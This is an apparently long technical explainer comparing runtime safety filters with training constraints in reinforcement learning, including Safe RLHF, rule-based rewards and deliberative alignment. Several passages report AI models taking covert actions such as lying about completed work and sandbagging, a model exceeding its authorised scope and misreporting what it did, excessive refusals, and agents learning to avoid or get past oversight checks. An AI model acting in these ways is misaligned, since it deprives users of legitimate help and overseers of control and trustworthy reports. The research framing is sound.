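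A neural network changes gradually, so its policy may drift past the limit and back instead of jumping. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the overshoot in terms of control engineering. The update of λ responds only to the accumulated excess, so λ is still high when the policy comes back within the limit. The paper adds terms that respond to the present excess and to how fast it is changing, which damps the swings. Oscillation is still a problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller to address it, tested so far only in simulation.

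These methods therefore guarantee little about behaviour during learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such training guarantees safety only in probability, and only after it has converged.

### Fixed penalties

The older alternative is to use a fixed penalty. If the designer subtracts 100 for each crash, a mountain trip is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average, which is more than the 6 for the other road, so the van always takes the mountain road. It still does at a penalty of 199, but at 201 a mountain trip is worth only 5.98 and the van never takes it. No fixed penalty reliably produces the coin toss, because at exactly 200 every mixture of the two roads is equally good.

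In practice, changing the penalty weight can abruptly change what a policy learns. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but was penalized for leaving a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very large penalties. With a weight of 5, it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward.

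Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, class constrained decision processes as a form of reward shaping, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats them as distinct because they measure reward and cost separately. Each is partly right. The designer specifies a limit separately from the reward, but at any moment the Lagrangian algorithm is training on a reward that includes a penalty.

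### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to respect the limit, not just the last one. Their algorithm, known as CPO, solves a small constrained problem at each update:

maximise the estimated J_R of the new policy

subject to its estimated J_C ≤ d, and to an average divergence from the old policy of at most δ

The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates come from data the old policy collected and become unreliable as the two policies diverge. CPO also puts a weight on cost, but it computes a new weight at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that no nearby policy satisfies it, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

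Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from acting under the new policy for one step. The bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the overshoot can be about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing once ε is above about 0.07. The bound also applies to the exact update, whereas the practical algorithm approximates it and estimates its terms from samples. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

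In experiments, CPO did much better than the bound, and on the simplest tasks it held the cost almost exactly at the limit. An alternating method with the same kind of policy update usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. With the four-legged robot, the alternating method kept roughly to the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose sharply because the λ needed to enforce the limit had increased faster than the method could adjust it.

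Later comparisons are less favourable to both methods. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards:

| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded by 1 run in 10 | Exceeded by 1 run in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' update | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| *Saute RL*'s own method | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

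The update with the damping terms had a lower average cost than training without a constraint, but its worst runs were worse. Limiting the average cost does not limit how much the cost varies between runs. *Saute RL* instead gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input, so that the policy can respond when the budget is nearly gone. This comparison comes from the *Saute RL* paper, and Stooke and colleagues report much better results for their own method on the benchmark they used.

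### Adding a rule about ice

An engineer could also write a rule for the van. The simplest rule always bars the mountain road, and the van then earns a reward of 6 with no crashes. But suppose all the crashes happen on the 2 percent of trips when there is ice on the pass, and a sensor can detect the ice. A rule that bars the mountain road only when the sensor reports ice gives an average reward of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92, also with no crashes.

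This is not an advantage of rules as such, because the gain comes from the sensor. A policy that receives the same reading can learn to take the valley road when there is ice. Whether it does so depends on the limit:

| Arrangement | Average reward | Expected crashes in 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10.00 | 2,000 |
| Policy without the sensor, limit of 1% | 8.00 | 1,000 |
| Rule barring the mountain road | 6.00 | 0 |
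| Rule barring it when there is ice | 9.92 | 0 |
| Policy with the sensor, limit of 1% | 9.96 | 1,000 |
| Policy with the sensor, limit of zero | 9.92 | 0 |

With the sensor and the old limit of 1 percent, the best policy drives onto the ice on half of the icy trips. Each of those trips ends in a crash but earns an extra 4 in reward, and the limit permits 1,000 of them. Under an expected-cost limit, a policy that maximises reward will use up the permitted cost whenever doing so increases its reward.

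The sensor makes the penalty much easier to choose, because any value above 4 per crash now keeps the van off the ice without keeping it off the mountain. A limit of zero also works here, but it makes learning more rigid, since the excess cost can never be negative and so λ can never decrease. It also violates Slater's condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted score while penalising large departures from the original model. If a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, the fixed-penalty problem arises again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists excessive refusals among the common failures of RLHF and gives too much weight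 on the safety reward as the likely cause.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Annotators judged separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was more harmful, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe under guidelines with 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model, and the harm judgements trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Training then maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, with λ updated as above. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53.1 to 2.5 percent.

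The written rule in this method is the guidelines that annotators follow when they label responses. Those labels train the cost model, which is then used to train the policy, and nobody can read the rule back out of either network. The cost limit is the only part the designer can still set as a number. Because the limit applies to the average over prompts, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +9.

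### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, keep the rule in written form further into training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they break the desired behaviour into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a brief apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". People decide which statements should hold for each type of request. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a score. The researchers fit the formula's weights to example responses so that better ones score higher than worse ones. Reinforcement learning then maximises the sum of this score and an ordinary helpfulness reward.

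The resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained with human feedback on safety. When the refusal policy changes, developers can edit the statements instead of collecting new labels, but they must still retrain the model. The statements stay with the training system, and the deployed model contains only their effect on θ.

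A rule that code can check can enter training in the same way. The check for the daily transfer limit described earlier could run on every proposed call in simulated tasks and return a cost of 1 for each call it would have blocked. The function would be the same as the runtime check, but its result would change θ instead of the executed action. The model would learn to stay under 500 in the tasks it practised on, but if it proposed a transfer of 600 after deployment, the transfer would still go through. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about this kind of automatic scoring, noting that a model rewarded for passing software tests can learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

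### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes another OpenAI method, which teaches the model the text of the rules. The researchers give a model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and ask it to reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and only the good ones go into the training set. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that a judge with access to the policy scores highly. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, so that training does not reward reasoning that merely looks good.

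The method thus trains the model to imitate reasoning that cites the rules, and then to give answers that a judge rates highly. The model memorises the rules. When it recalls a clause and applies it, a person can read that step in its written reasoning, which neither Safe RLHF nor rule-based rewards makes possible. But the model may also recall the clause wrongly, or conclude that it doesn't apply, and still output its answer.

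### How often trained models still fail

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a test of this method against deliberate misbehaviour, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short set of principles. The main one forbids *covert actions*, such as lying about completed work, secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then ran the models through 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

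Training reduced the rate of covert actions about thirtyfold, and the reduction carried over to situations the training had not included. At the remaining rate of 0.4 percent, 100,000 situations of the same kind would still produce 400 covert actions. The evaluations were designed to elicit covert actions, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. However, after training, the models' reasoning mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising an evaluation.

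Newer models do not always have lower rates of unsafe behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. The attacks were simulated, and the article gives no rates.

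On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times gave a wrong account of what it had or hadn't done. The reports contain no failure rates, so these results can't be compared with the 0.4 percent.

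GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a difficult task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This looks like the van's problem of setting a penalty, with persistence rewarded and exceeding the scope penalized. But OpenAI is still investigating what caused the change, and a poor balance between the two is only one possibility.

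### What training can reach

The failures in GPT-6.1 Astra's tests also show why developers don't just write rules instead of training the model. A runtime check could block outside tools that are not on a list. It would be much less able to catch an agent's misleading summary of its own work, because no one can write a function that separates fair summaries from misleading ones. People can still recognise many misleading summaries, and their judgments are enough to train on. A few thousand comparisons can move a model towards honest reports, a suitable tone or a sense of when to ask before going on. The paired AgentHarm requests would also be hard to tell apart with a rule, because they differed mainly in intent.

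Training can also make an agent more likely to carry out duties that blocking can't enforce, such as confirming a payment. Its effects may carry over to cases nobody thought of, as they did in Schoen and colleagues' evaluations, while a runtime rule about one file-deletion tool has no effect on another.

All of this is only a tendency, because the algorithm chooses θ according to J_R and J_C, which are averages over the situations that arise in training. They place no constraint on what π does in states that never came up, and very little on what it does in states that rarely did. Suppose the van without the sensor has learned to toss its coin, and then in a hard winter the pass is icy on 10 percent of days instead of 2. The policy now crashes on 5 percent of its trips, five times the limit, although its parameters have not changed and it met the constraint in training.

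Even in a normal winter, engineers can only estimate the crash rate from a sample of trips. A policy whose true crash rate is 1.5 percent has about a 12 percent chance of crashing ten times or fewer in 1,000 trips, which would make it appear to meet a 1 percent limit. Rarer failures take far more testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 trips, engineers need about 30,000 trips without a failure, and those trips have to resemble the ones the van will make after deployment.

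## Runtime checks and training constraints compared

Engineers don't need 30,000 trips to find out whether a rule barring the van from an icy pass works. They have to show that the sensor detects ice and that no command can send the van up the mountain when it does. The evidence they need is therefore quite different from the evidence for a trained policy, and the two methods differ in other practical ways:

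| | Runtime check | Training constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Covers each action if the model and facts are right; covers only an average if the check is a classifier | Covers the average cost over the situations met in training |
| Knowledge needed | A way to recognise a violation before it happens, and a safe alternative | A way to recognise violations afterwards, and many examples |
| Unfamiliar situations | Handles any proposal, but only in conditions that the model includes | May carry over to new conditions, without a guarantee |
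| Cost at each step | Microseconds for a simple rule, much more for a simulation or a model acting as judge | None after training |
| Changing or auditing a rule | Edit the rule and recompute the check; each override leaves a record | Retrain the policy; auditors can only sample its behaviour |
| When the component fails | Proposals run unchecked, or the system stops | Violations become more common, with no alarm |

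A check's guarantee holds under stated conditions, which Hsu and colleagues call the *operational design domain*, a term from the self-driving industry. These conditions might specify the terrain, the weather and the behaviour of nearby vehicles. Within that domain, the check prevents a specified kind of failure on every trip. A cost limit also has a domain, the mix of situations in training, but it is much harder to write down. Nobody can tell whether a particular winter morning belongs to the mix over which the van's average was 1 percent.

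A runtime check usually requires more knowledge than a training constraint. To stop an action before it does harm, the check needs a model of the action's consequences and a bound on the model's error. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) put a predictive filter on a small quadrotor. The largest error they measured between the model and the real drone was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The filter's formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the largest errors they measured. A training constraint needs no such model, but the policy has to learn from its violations. Policies trained in simulation without the filter broke the drone's limits on 67 to 83 percent of training steps, which would be unacceptable on real hardware.

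A runtime check built on a correct model works as well on unfamiliar actions as on familiar ones, because it tests each proposed action in the same way. But it offers no protection against a hazard that the model leaves out, whereas a trained policy may avoid the hazard because it resembles something in the training data. A learned check has the same weaknesses as a trained policy when actions or situations are unfamiliar. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to filter the actions of several simulated robots. When the researchers left the recordings of a cautious backup controller out of the filter's training data, the share of safe runs on their simplest task fell from 100 to 84 percent on average. They suggest that the network was misjudging actions unlike those in its data.

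How much a runtime check slows a system depends on the method and on what else the system has to compute. The predictive filter raised the time for one step of drone training from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds in a fast simulator, but only from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds in a slower, more realistic one. Zhang and colleagues replaced the search for a safe action with a single pass through a network. This was 18 times faster than testing 1,025 candidate actions, but it removed any formal guarantee.

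One check can also serve many policies. Oh and colleagues point out that a filter has to be computed only once, as long as the system's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same, while a training constraint has to be imposed again on each new policy. If the definition of failure changes, the designer may have to recompute the safe set, or retrain the filter if it is a network. An auditor can't read the rule from a network filter's parameters either.

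When a check crashes, the system either lets calls through or blocks them, depending on what the designer chose. Letting them through can be worse than never having had a check, because the policy may have come to rely on the check. One of the drone policies, which had been trained with a filter, earned a return of 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off.

A check can also work correctly and still have no safe action to choose. Projection is then undefined because there is no nearest safe action. The *FAITH* filter instead moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues pushed a humanoid robot near an area that represented a person. The robot stayed out of the area in 85 percent of trials with the filter, sometimes by falling away from it, and in 22 percent without a filter. A simpler filter based on a barrier function kept it out in 84.5 percent.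 A training constraint adds no separate part that could break or have no safe action to choose, but it can fail when conditions change, as the van's did in the hard winter, when the crash rate rose fivefold although the policy had not changed.

### A theorem about perfect filters

Oh and colleagues, in a conference paper published in July 2026, prove that under ideal conditions a runtime check removes no option that the best safe policy would use. In that case, the check can restrict a policy's options without lowering the highest reward a safe policy can earn.

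Their goal is the highest expected return among policies whose probability of ever failing is zero. They call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in the maximal safe set. The perfect filter is the least restrictive check described earlier, and it satisfies two conditions:

- check(*s*, *u*) is always a safe action.
- check(*s*, *u*) = *u* whenever *u* is already safe.

The policy trains with this filter in place. It proposes *u*, but the reward and the next state depend on check(*s*, *u*). The theorem states that the system never fails during training, whatever the policy proposes, and that any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this filtered one. It also states that if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered problem, running that policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's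 return.

Safety follows by the same induction as for Simplex switching.

The filter can be treated as part of the environment. If neither the filter nor the environment changes over time, the filtered problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so convergence proofs for such processes apply to it directly.

The argument for optimality compares two equations. Let V(*s*) be the best return achievable from state *s*. In the filtered problem,

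V(s) = max over all u of { r(s, check(s, u)) + γ E[V(next state)] }

where the next state follows from the executed action. If the policy could choose only safe actions and there were no filter, the equation would be

V(s) = max over safe u of { r(s, u) + γ E[V(next state)] }

By the first condition, check(*s*, *u*) is always a safe action. By the second, the policy can have any safe action executed by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of executed actions. Since γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. A policy earns the same return in the filtered problem as it does when run through the filter in the real one, so the result for policies within ε of the best follows.

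The car 14 m from the wall illustrates this. Its policy can propose accelerations of −5, −2, 0 or +2 m/s², and the check replaces 0 and +2 with full braking (−5). The executed action is therefore always −5 or −2, and the policy can get either by proposing it. So the best of the four proposals has the same value as the best of the two safe actions.

If the check also blocks −2, as it did when the designer allowed for a 2 m sensor error, only −5 remains, and training cannot restore −2. An over-cautious filter still keeps training safe, and the policy can still converge, but only to the best policy the filter permits. The optimality claim therefore depends on having a least restrictive filter, which, as noted earlier, is infeasible to compute for most robots.

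The other assumptions vary in how demanding they are. Bounded rewards are easy to arrange. A safe start is easy in simulation, where Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues drew new starting states until the filter could certify one, but a push may move a deployed robot out of the safe set. The environment and the filter must also stay the same over time, which excludes brakes that wear and filters that are still learning. Zhang and colleagues' filter changes throughout training and is only approximate, so they cite the theorem for an ideal filter and say it doesn't cover theirs.

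The definition of a safe action covers every outcome with a non-zero probability, however unlikely. Engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a bell curve, which gives some probability to disturbances of any size. If a large enough disturbance could always cause failure, no action is safe and the safe set is empty. The theorem therefore applies only if the designer sets a firm bound on the disturbance.

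Convergence also depends on conditions. Oh and colleagues give Q-learning with a table of values as one example of an algorithm that can converge, and note that requirements such as adequate exploration must hold in the filtered problem too. There is generally no such proof for large neural networks. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equality of optimal values but find that projection can make learning harder through what they call *action aliasing*. For example, if the check projects both 0 and +2 to −0.91 m/s², both proposals get the same reward, and the learner gets no indication that 0 was closer to being safe.

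*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) extends the separation of safety and performance to games between two robots. If both robots have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. This result is stronger than the earlier separation result, but it also assumes perfect filters, which are difficult to achieve.

### The car experiments

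Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmarks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a similar wall. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

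Both filters used a fallback policy trained beforehand. The *value-based filter* used a neural network to estimate whether the car would remain safe. The *rollout-based filter*, a form of model predictive shielding, simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps to check whether the car could reach a near-standstill, the known safe state. Both filters were applied to task policies trained with *soft actor-critic*, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The baselines were soft actor-critic without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost.

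| Method | Violations during training | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Level with soft actor-critic | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Level with soft actor-critic | Level with soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic | Most on Circle | Level with both filters | Below the rollout-based filter |
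| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower; caught up with further training | Very low; with further training, level with soft actor-critic |

The rollout-based filter's perfect record is good evidence that a valid filter can protect a car while it learns. A filter can't create a better policy than those already available, so its higher return on Circle can't follow from the theorem, and ordinary soft actor-critic must have stopped short of the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by keeping the car away from crashes, which made more of its experience useful.

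The comparison was less even than it appears. The fallback policy took 2 million steps to train, 20 times the budget for the Goal task, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations. CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and the others had 256, according to the appendix, although the main text describes them as equal in size. The smaller networks may not fully explain CPO's poor results, since it did not converge when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried it on their drone tasks.

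Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The network made errors, and the rollout-based filter rejected any action from which its particular fallback couldn't stop the car in time. The experiments suggest that a fairly permissive filter can be good enough on two simple tasks, but they don't test the theorem.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to doing so with a point that moves along a line. The point must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward encourages it to move to places 2 units away. The problem is simple enough to solve exactly, and the best possible safe return is −219.37. A policy trained with a filter in place, based on the exact solution, reached −219.40.

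### The dispute over lost performance

Oh and colleagues present their theorem as correcting the misconception that filtering inevitably reduces performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) is among the works they cite for this misconception, but it claims only that projecting a policy's actions onto a safe set may lose optimality if the learning algorithm disregards the projection, and it looks for ways to account for it. This is compatible with the theorem, which requires the filter to be present throughout training. Oh and colleagues call their policy "agnostic" to the filter because it receives no information about the filter, although it is trained with the filter in place.

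The drone experiments show how much this matters. The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, safe starts and a penalty of 1 on corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |

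Adding the filter to a finished policy reduced its return by 22. Some of that loss comes from the rule itself, because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, and a drone that stays inside can't follow it exactly. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of the 22, and training without it but with a simple penalty for violations recovered 10. On the real drone with the filter running, the return was 264 for the policy trained with neither, 316 for the one trained with the filter, and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the policy learning to stay away from the limits, by either method. The differences in simulation are no larger than the variation between runs.

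The high jerkiness in the first row is the chatter described earlier, which designers can reduce without retraining the policy. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a filter that minimises its corrections over several future steps instead of one. This reduced the average swing near a limit from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. Making the smallest correction now may lead to larger ones later, so *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes minimising the total cost of intervention, and derives a condition under which this does better than a conventional filter.

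Training with the filter doesn't fix over-caution, which is a separate problem. On the point-on-a-line task, Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy behind a cruder filter that ignored the limit on acceleration. With a cautious setting, the policy reached only −241.39, even though it had trained with the filter throughout. A less cautious setting gave −187.46, but every run was unsafe. In a version of the Circle task, they kept their own filter but stopped training the policy through it, and the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. The filter also learned from different data and became slightly less safe, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that change.

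Adding a filter to a policy trained without one can preserve safety but make the task impossible. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that could park in any of four places. The learned policy, trained with a penalty for collisions but no filter, proposed a route to each place and weighted the routes by preference. They then added a wall across the favoured side. In their example, the unfiltered car drove into the wall. Because a conventional filter received and corrected only the favourite route, it stopped the car in front of the wall and reached a parking place in none of 50 trials. A filter that considered all four routes together and looked two seconds ahead had no collisions and succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, half of which included the wall.

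Jun and Joa also give a limit on how much return a filter can cost a policy that trained without it:

loss ≤ √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's choices, and ε is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any single action compared with the policy's average. The bound has the same form as CPO's bound on overshoot and is just as loose. It is also uninformative when δ is infinite, which happens if the policy spreads its choices over a continuous range and the filter always returns a single action.

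The theorem and the reports of lost performance mostly concern different arrangements. The theorem applies once learning has finished, with a perfect filter present in both training and deployment. The reports mostly concern filters that are over-cautious, added after training, or both. A designer who adds a rough filter to an already trained policy should expect to lose performance.

### Using both layers

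The drone results also support using both methods. When the researchers removed the filter, all the policies broke the limits, including those trained with penalties. With the filter, none did, and the policies that had learned to avoid the limits flew better. Training reduces how many proposals the runtime check has to correct, and the check stops the remaining violations.

Training can also teach a policy to follow rules that a runtime check can't enforce, such as the duty to confirm a payment or to report honestly. The check matters more for an irreversible action with a clear rule, such as a transfer over the daily limit, because even if training makes violations rare, a single one can permanently lose someone's money.

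Training constraints make violations rarer, so a larger share of the runtime check's blocks are false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 proposals.

Multiplying the failure rates of training and the runtime check gives the right result only if the check is as likely to miss the violations that survive training as any others. Suppose the untrained agent proposed 1,000 violating actions, and the check stopped 950 obvious ones and missed 50 disguised ones, a miss rate of 5 percent. Training then removes all but 10 of the obvious violations but only half of the disguised ones, perhaps because the people who labelled the training examples overlooked some of the same disguises. Of the 35 violations that remain, 25 get through, whereas multiplying the rates would predict about two. The same check now has a miss rate of 71 percent.

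The layers are most likely to fail together when they share a sensor, a rule, a model or experience. If a policy and its check read the same faulty distance sensor, both will treat the wall as 2 m further away than it is. If developers use one function as both the training cost and the runtime check, any gap in the rule affects both. For example, the transfer rule that counts two accounts as two recipients would not penalise the agent during training for splitting a payment, and would not stop it from doing so at runtime. Sah and colleagues used the same language model as agent and judge, so a misunderstanding of the airline's policy could affect both the proposal and the verdict. Zhang and colleagues' filter and policy learn from overlapping experience, so both may be unreliable in states that the robot has rarely visited.

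Designers can reduce this overlap by giving the check its own source of information. The airline gates took the fare class from the database, while the model relied partly on what the customer had said. The cooling plants also had some separation, since the building's system applied its own safety checks to the learned controller's settings. However, if both used the same thermometer, a fault in it could still cause errors in both.

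## What a policy learns when its actions are overridden

A check that runs during training affects the policy indirectly, by changing which actions the system carries out and therefore which states and rewards appear in the data that the algorithm uses to adjust θ. If engineers add the check after training has finished, it doesn't change what the policy proposes.

A policy trained with overrides active may respond in three ways. It may keep proposing whatever actions would be best without the overrides. It may leave part of the task, such as braking, to the check and then fail without it. Or it may learn to steer toward situations where the check intervenes less often, which is useful if that means staying away from a wall but harmful if it means avoiding supervision. The outcome depends heavily on the learning algorithm, especially on whether it records the proposed action or the executed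 one.

### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover overrides. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor, plus a function

P_A(a | π, s)

Without a check, the probability that the system executes action a in state s equals the probability that the policy π chooses a in that state. A mask sets this probability to zero for every forbidden action and raises the probabilities of the allowed actions in proportion.

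The function takes the whole policy as an input, whereas most of the checks described so far use only the current state and the proposed action. It can therefore represent a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator, or examines a network's internal activations, before letting it act. It can also represent unintended changes, such as damage to a robot's motors.

### How the learning rules differ

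Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return from executing action a in state s and then carrying on. After each step they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction and s′ is the next state. In Langlois and Everitt's versions, a is always the executed action. The algorithms differ in their choice of a′, the action they use to value the next state:

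| Algorithm | a′ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | the action with the highest estimate in s′ |
| Virtual Sarsa | an action drawn from the policy in s′, even if the system executes another |
| Empirical Sarsa | the action that the system executes in s′ |

Without a check, the two kinds of Sarsa are the same algorithm.

The Q-learning rule doesn't include the check. The reward and the next state depend only on the state and the executed action, whoever chose that action, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate. Overrides affect how often each action is executed, but not the value its estimate moves towards. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values therefore converges to the values of the original problem, without the check. The resulting policy would be best if nobody ever intervened. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values, as long as its policy gradually stops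 exploring and settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

Both proofs require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A check that always blocks an action prevents this, so the system never learns that action's value.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in the next state because it uses the action the system executes there. If the check often substitutes a poor action in some state, the estimated value of reaching that state falls. But when the policy chooses an action in its current state, it compares the values of executing each one, as if the check would let them all through.

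Other algorithms maximise reward directly. An *evolution strategy*, for example, tests many variants of a policy and moves towards those with the highest total reward. That total includes every effect of the safety check, so the policy that maximises it fully accounts for overrides.

Suppose the delivery van now has to choose a junction before it chooses a road. From the south junction, the only road pays 6. From the north junction, a forest road pays 8 and the mountain road pays 10, but a barrier turns the van back without pay on nine of every ten attempts to take the mountain road. Ignoring discounting, the algorithms reach these results:

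| Algorithm | Recorded action | Estimated value of mountain road | Estimated value of north junction | Learned choice | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | executed | 10 | 10 | north, then mountain | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | executed | 10 | 1 | south | 6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | neither | none | none | north, then forest | 8 |
| Q-learning | proposed | 1 | 8 | north, then forest | 8 |

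In the first row, the algorithm values the mountain road at 10 because the van earns 10 whenever it actually drives there. The nine failures count against "turn back", the action the van executed. Empirical Sarsa overvalues the mountain road in the same way, but it learns that arriving at the north junction earns only 1 on average, so it avoids the junction and misses the forest road.

The last row differs from the first only in what the learner records. If it records "mountain" each time the policy proposes it, nine of ten entries show a reward of zero, and the estimate drops to 1. The barrier is then part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem. This difference in recording explains how Q-learning can find the best policy under a perfect filter in their proof but ignore the filter in Langlois and Everitt's.

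Empirical Sarsa may also fail to converge because no stable policy exists. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the system replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, that action has the highest value, so the policy moves towards always choosing it. Once it does, the system starts replacing the action, the action's value drops, and the policy moves away from it.

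### Safely interruptible agents

Some researchers have wanted agents whose learning ignores overrides, because an agent that loses reward when people interrupt it may learn to prevent interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) modelled an interruption as a temporary switch from the agent's policy to a fixed one. According to Langlois and Everitt, the paper showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore such interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to any kind of override, including one that depends on the whole policy.

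A policy could reduce overrides in two ways. It could steer towards states where the check interferes less, or it could change its proposed actions or its structure to get past the check in the present state. Reward maximisation can favour both. Empirical Sarsa can favour only the first, because it ignores the present override. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa favour neither, provided they record the executed actions.

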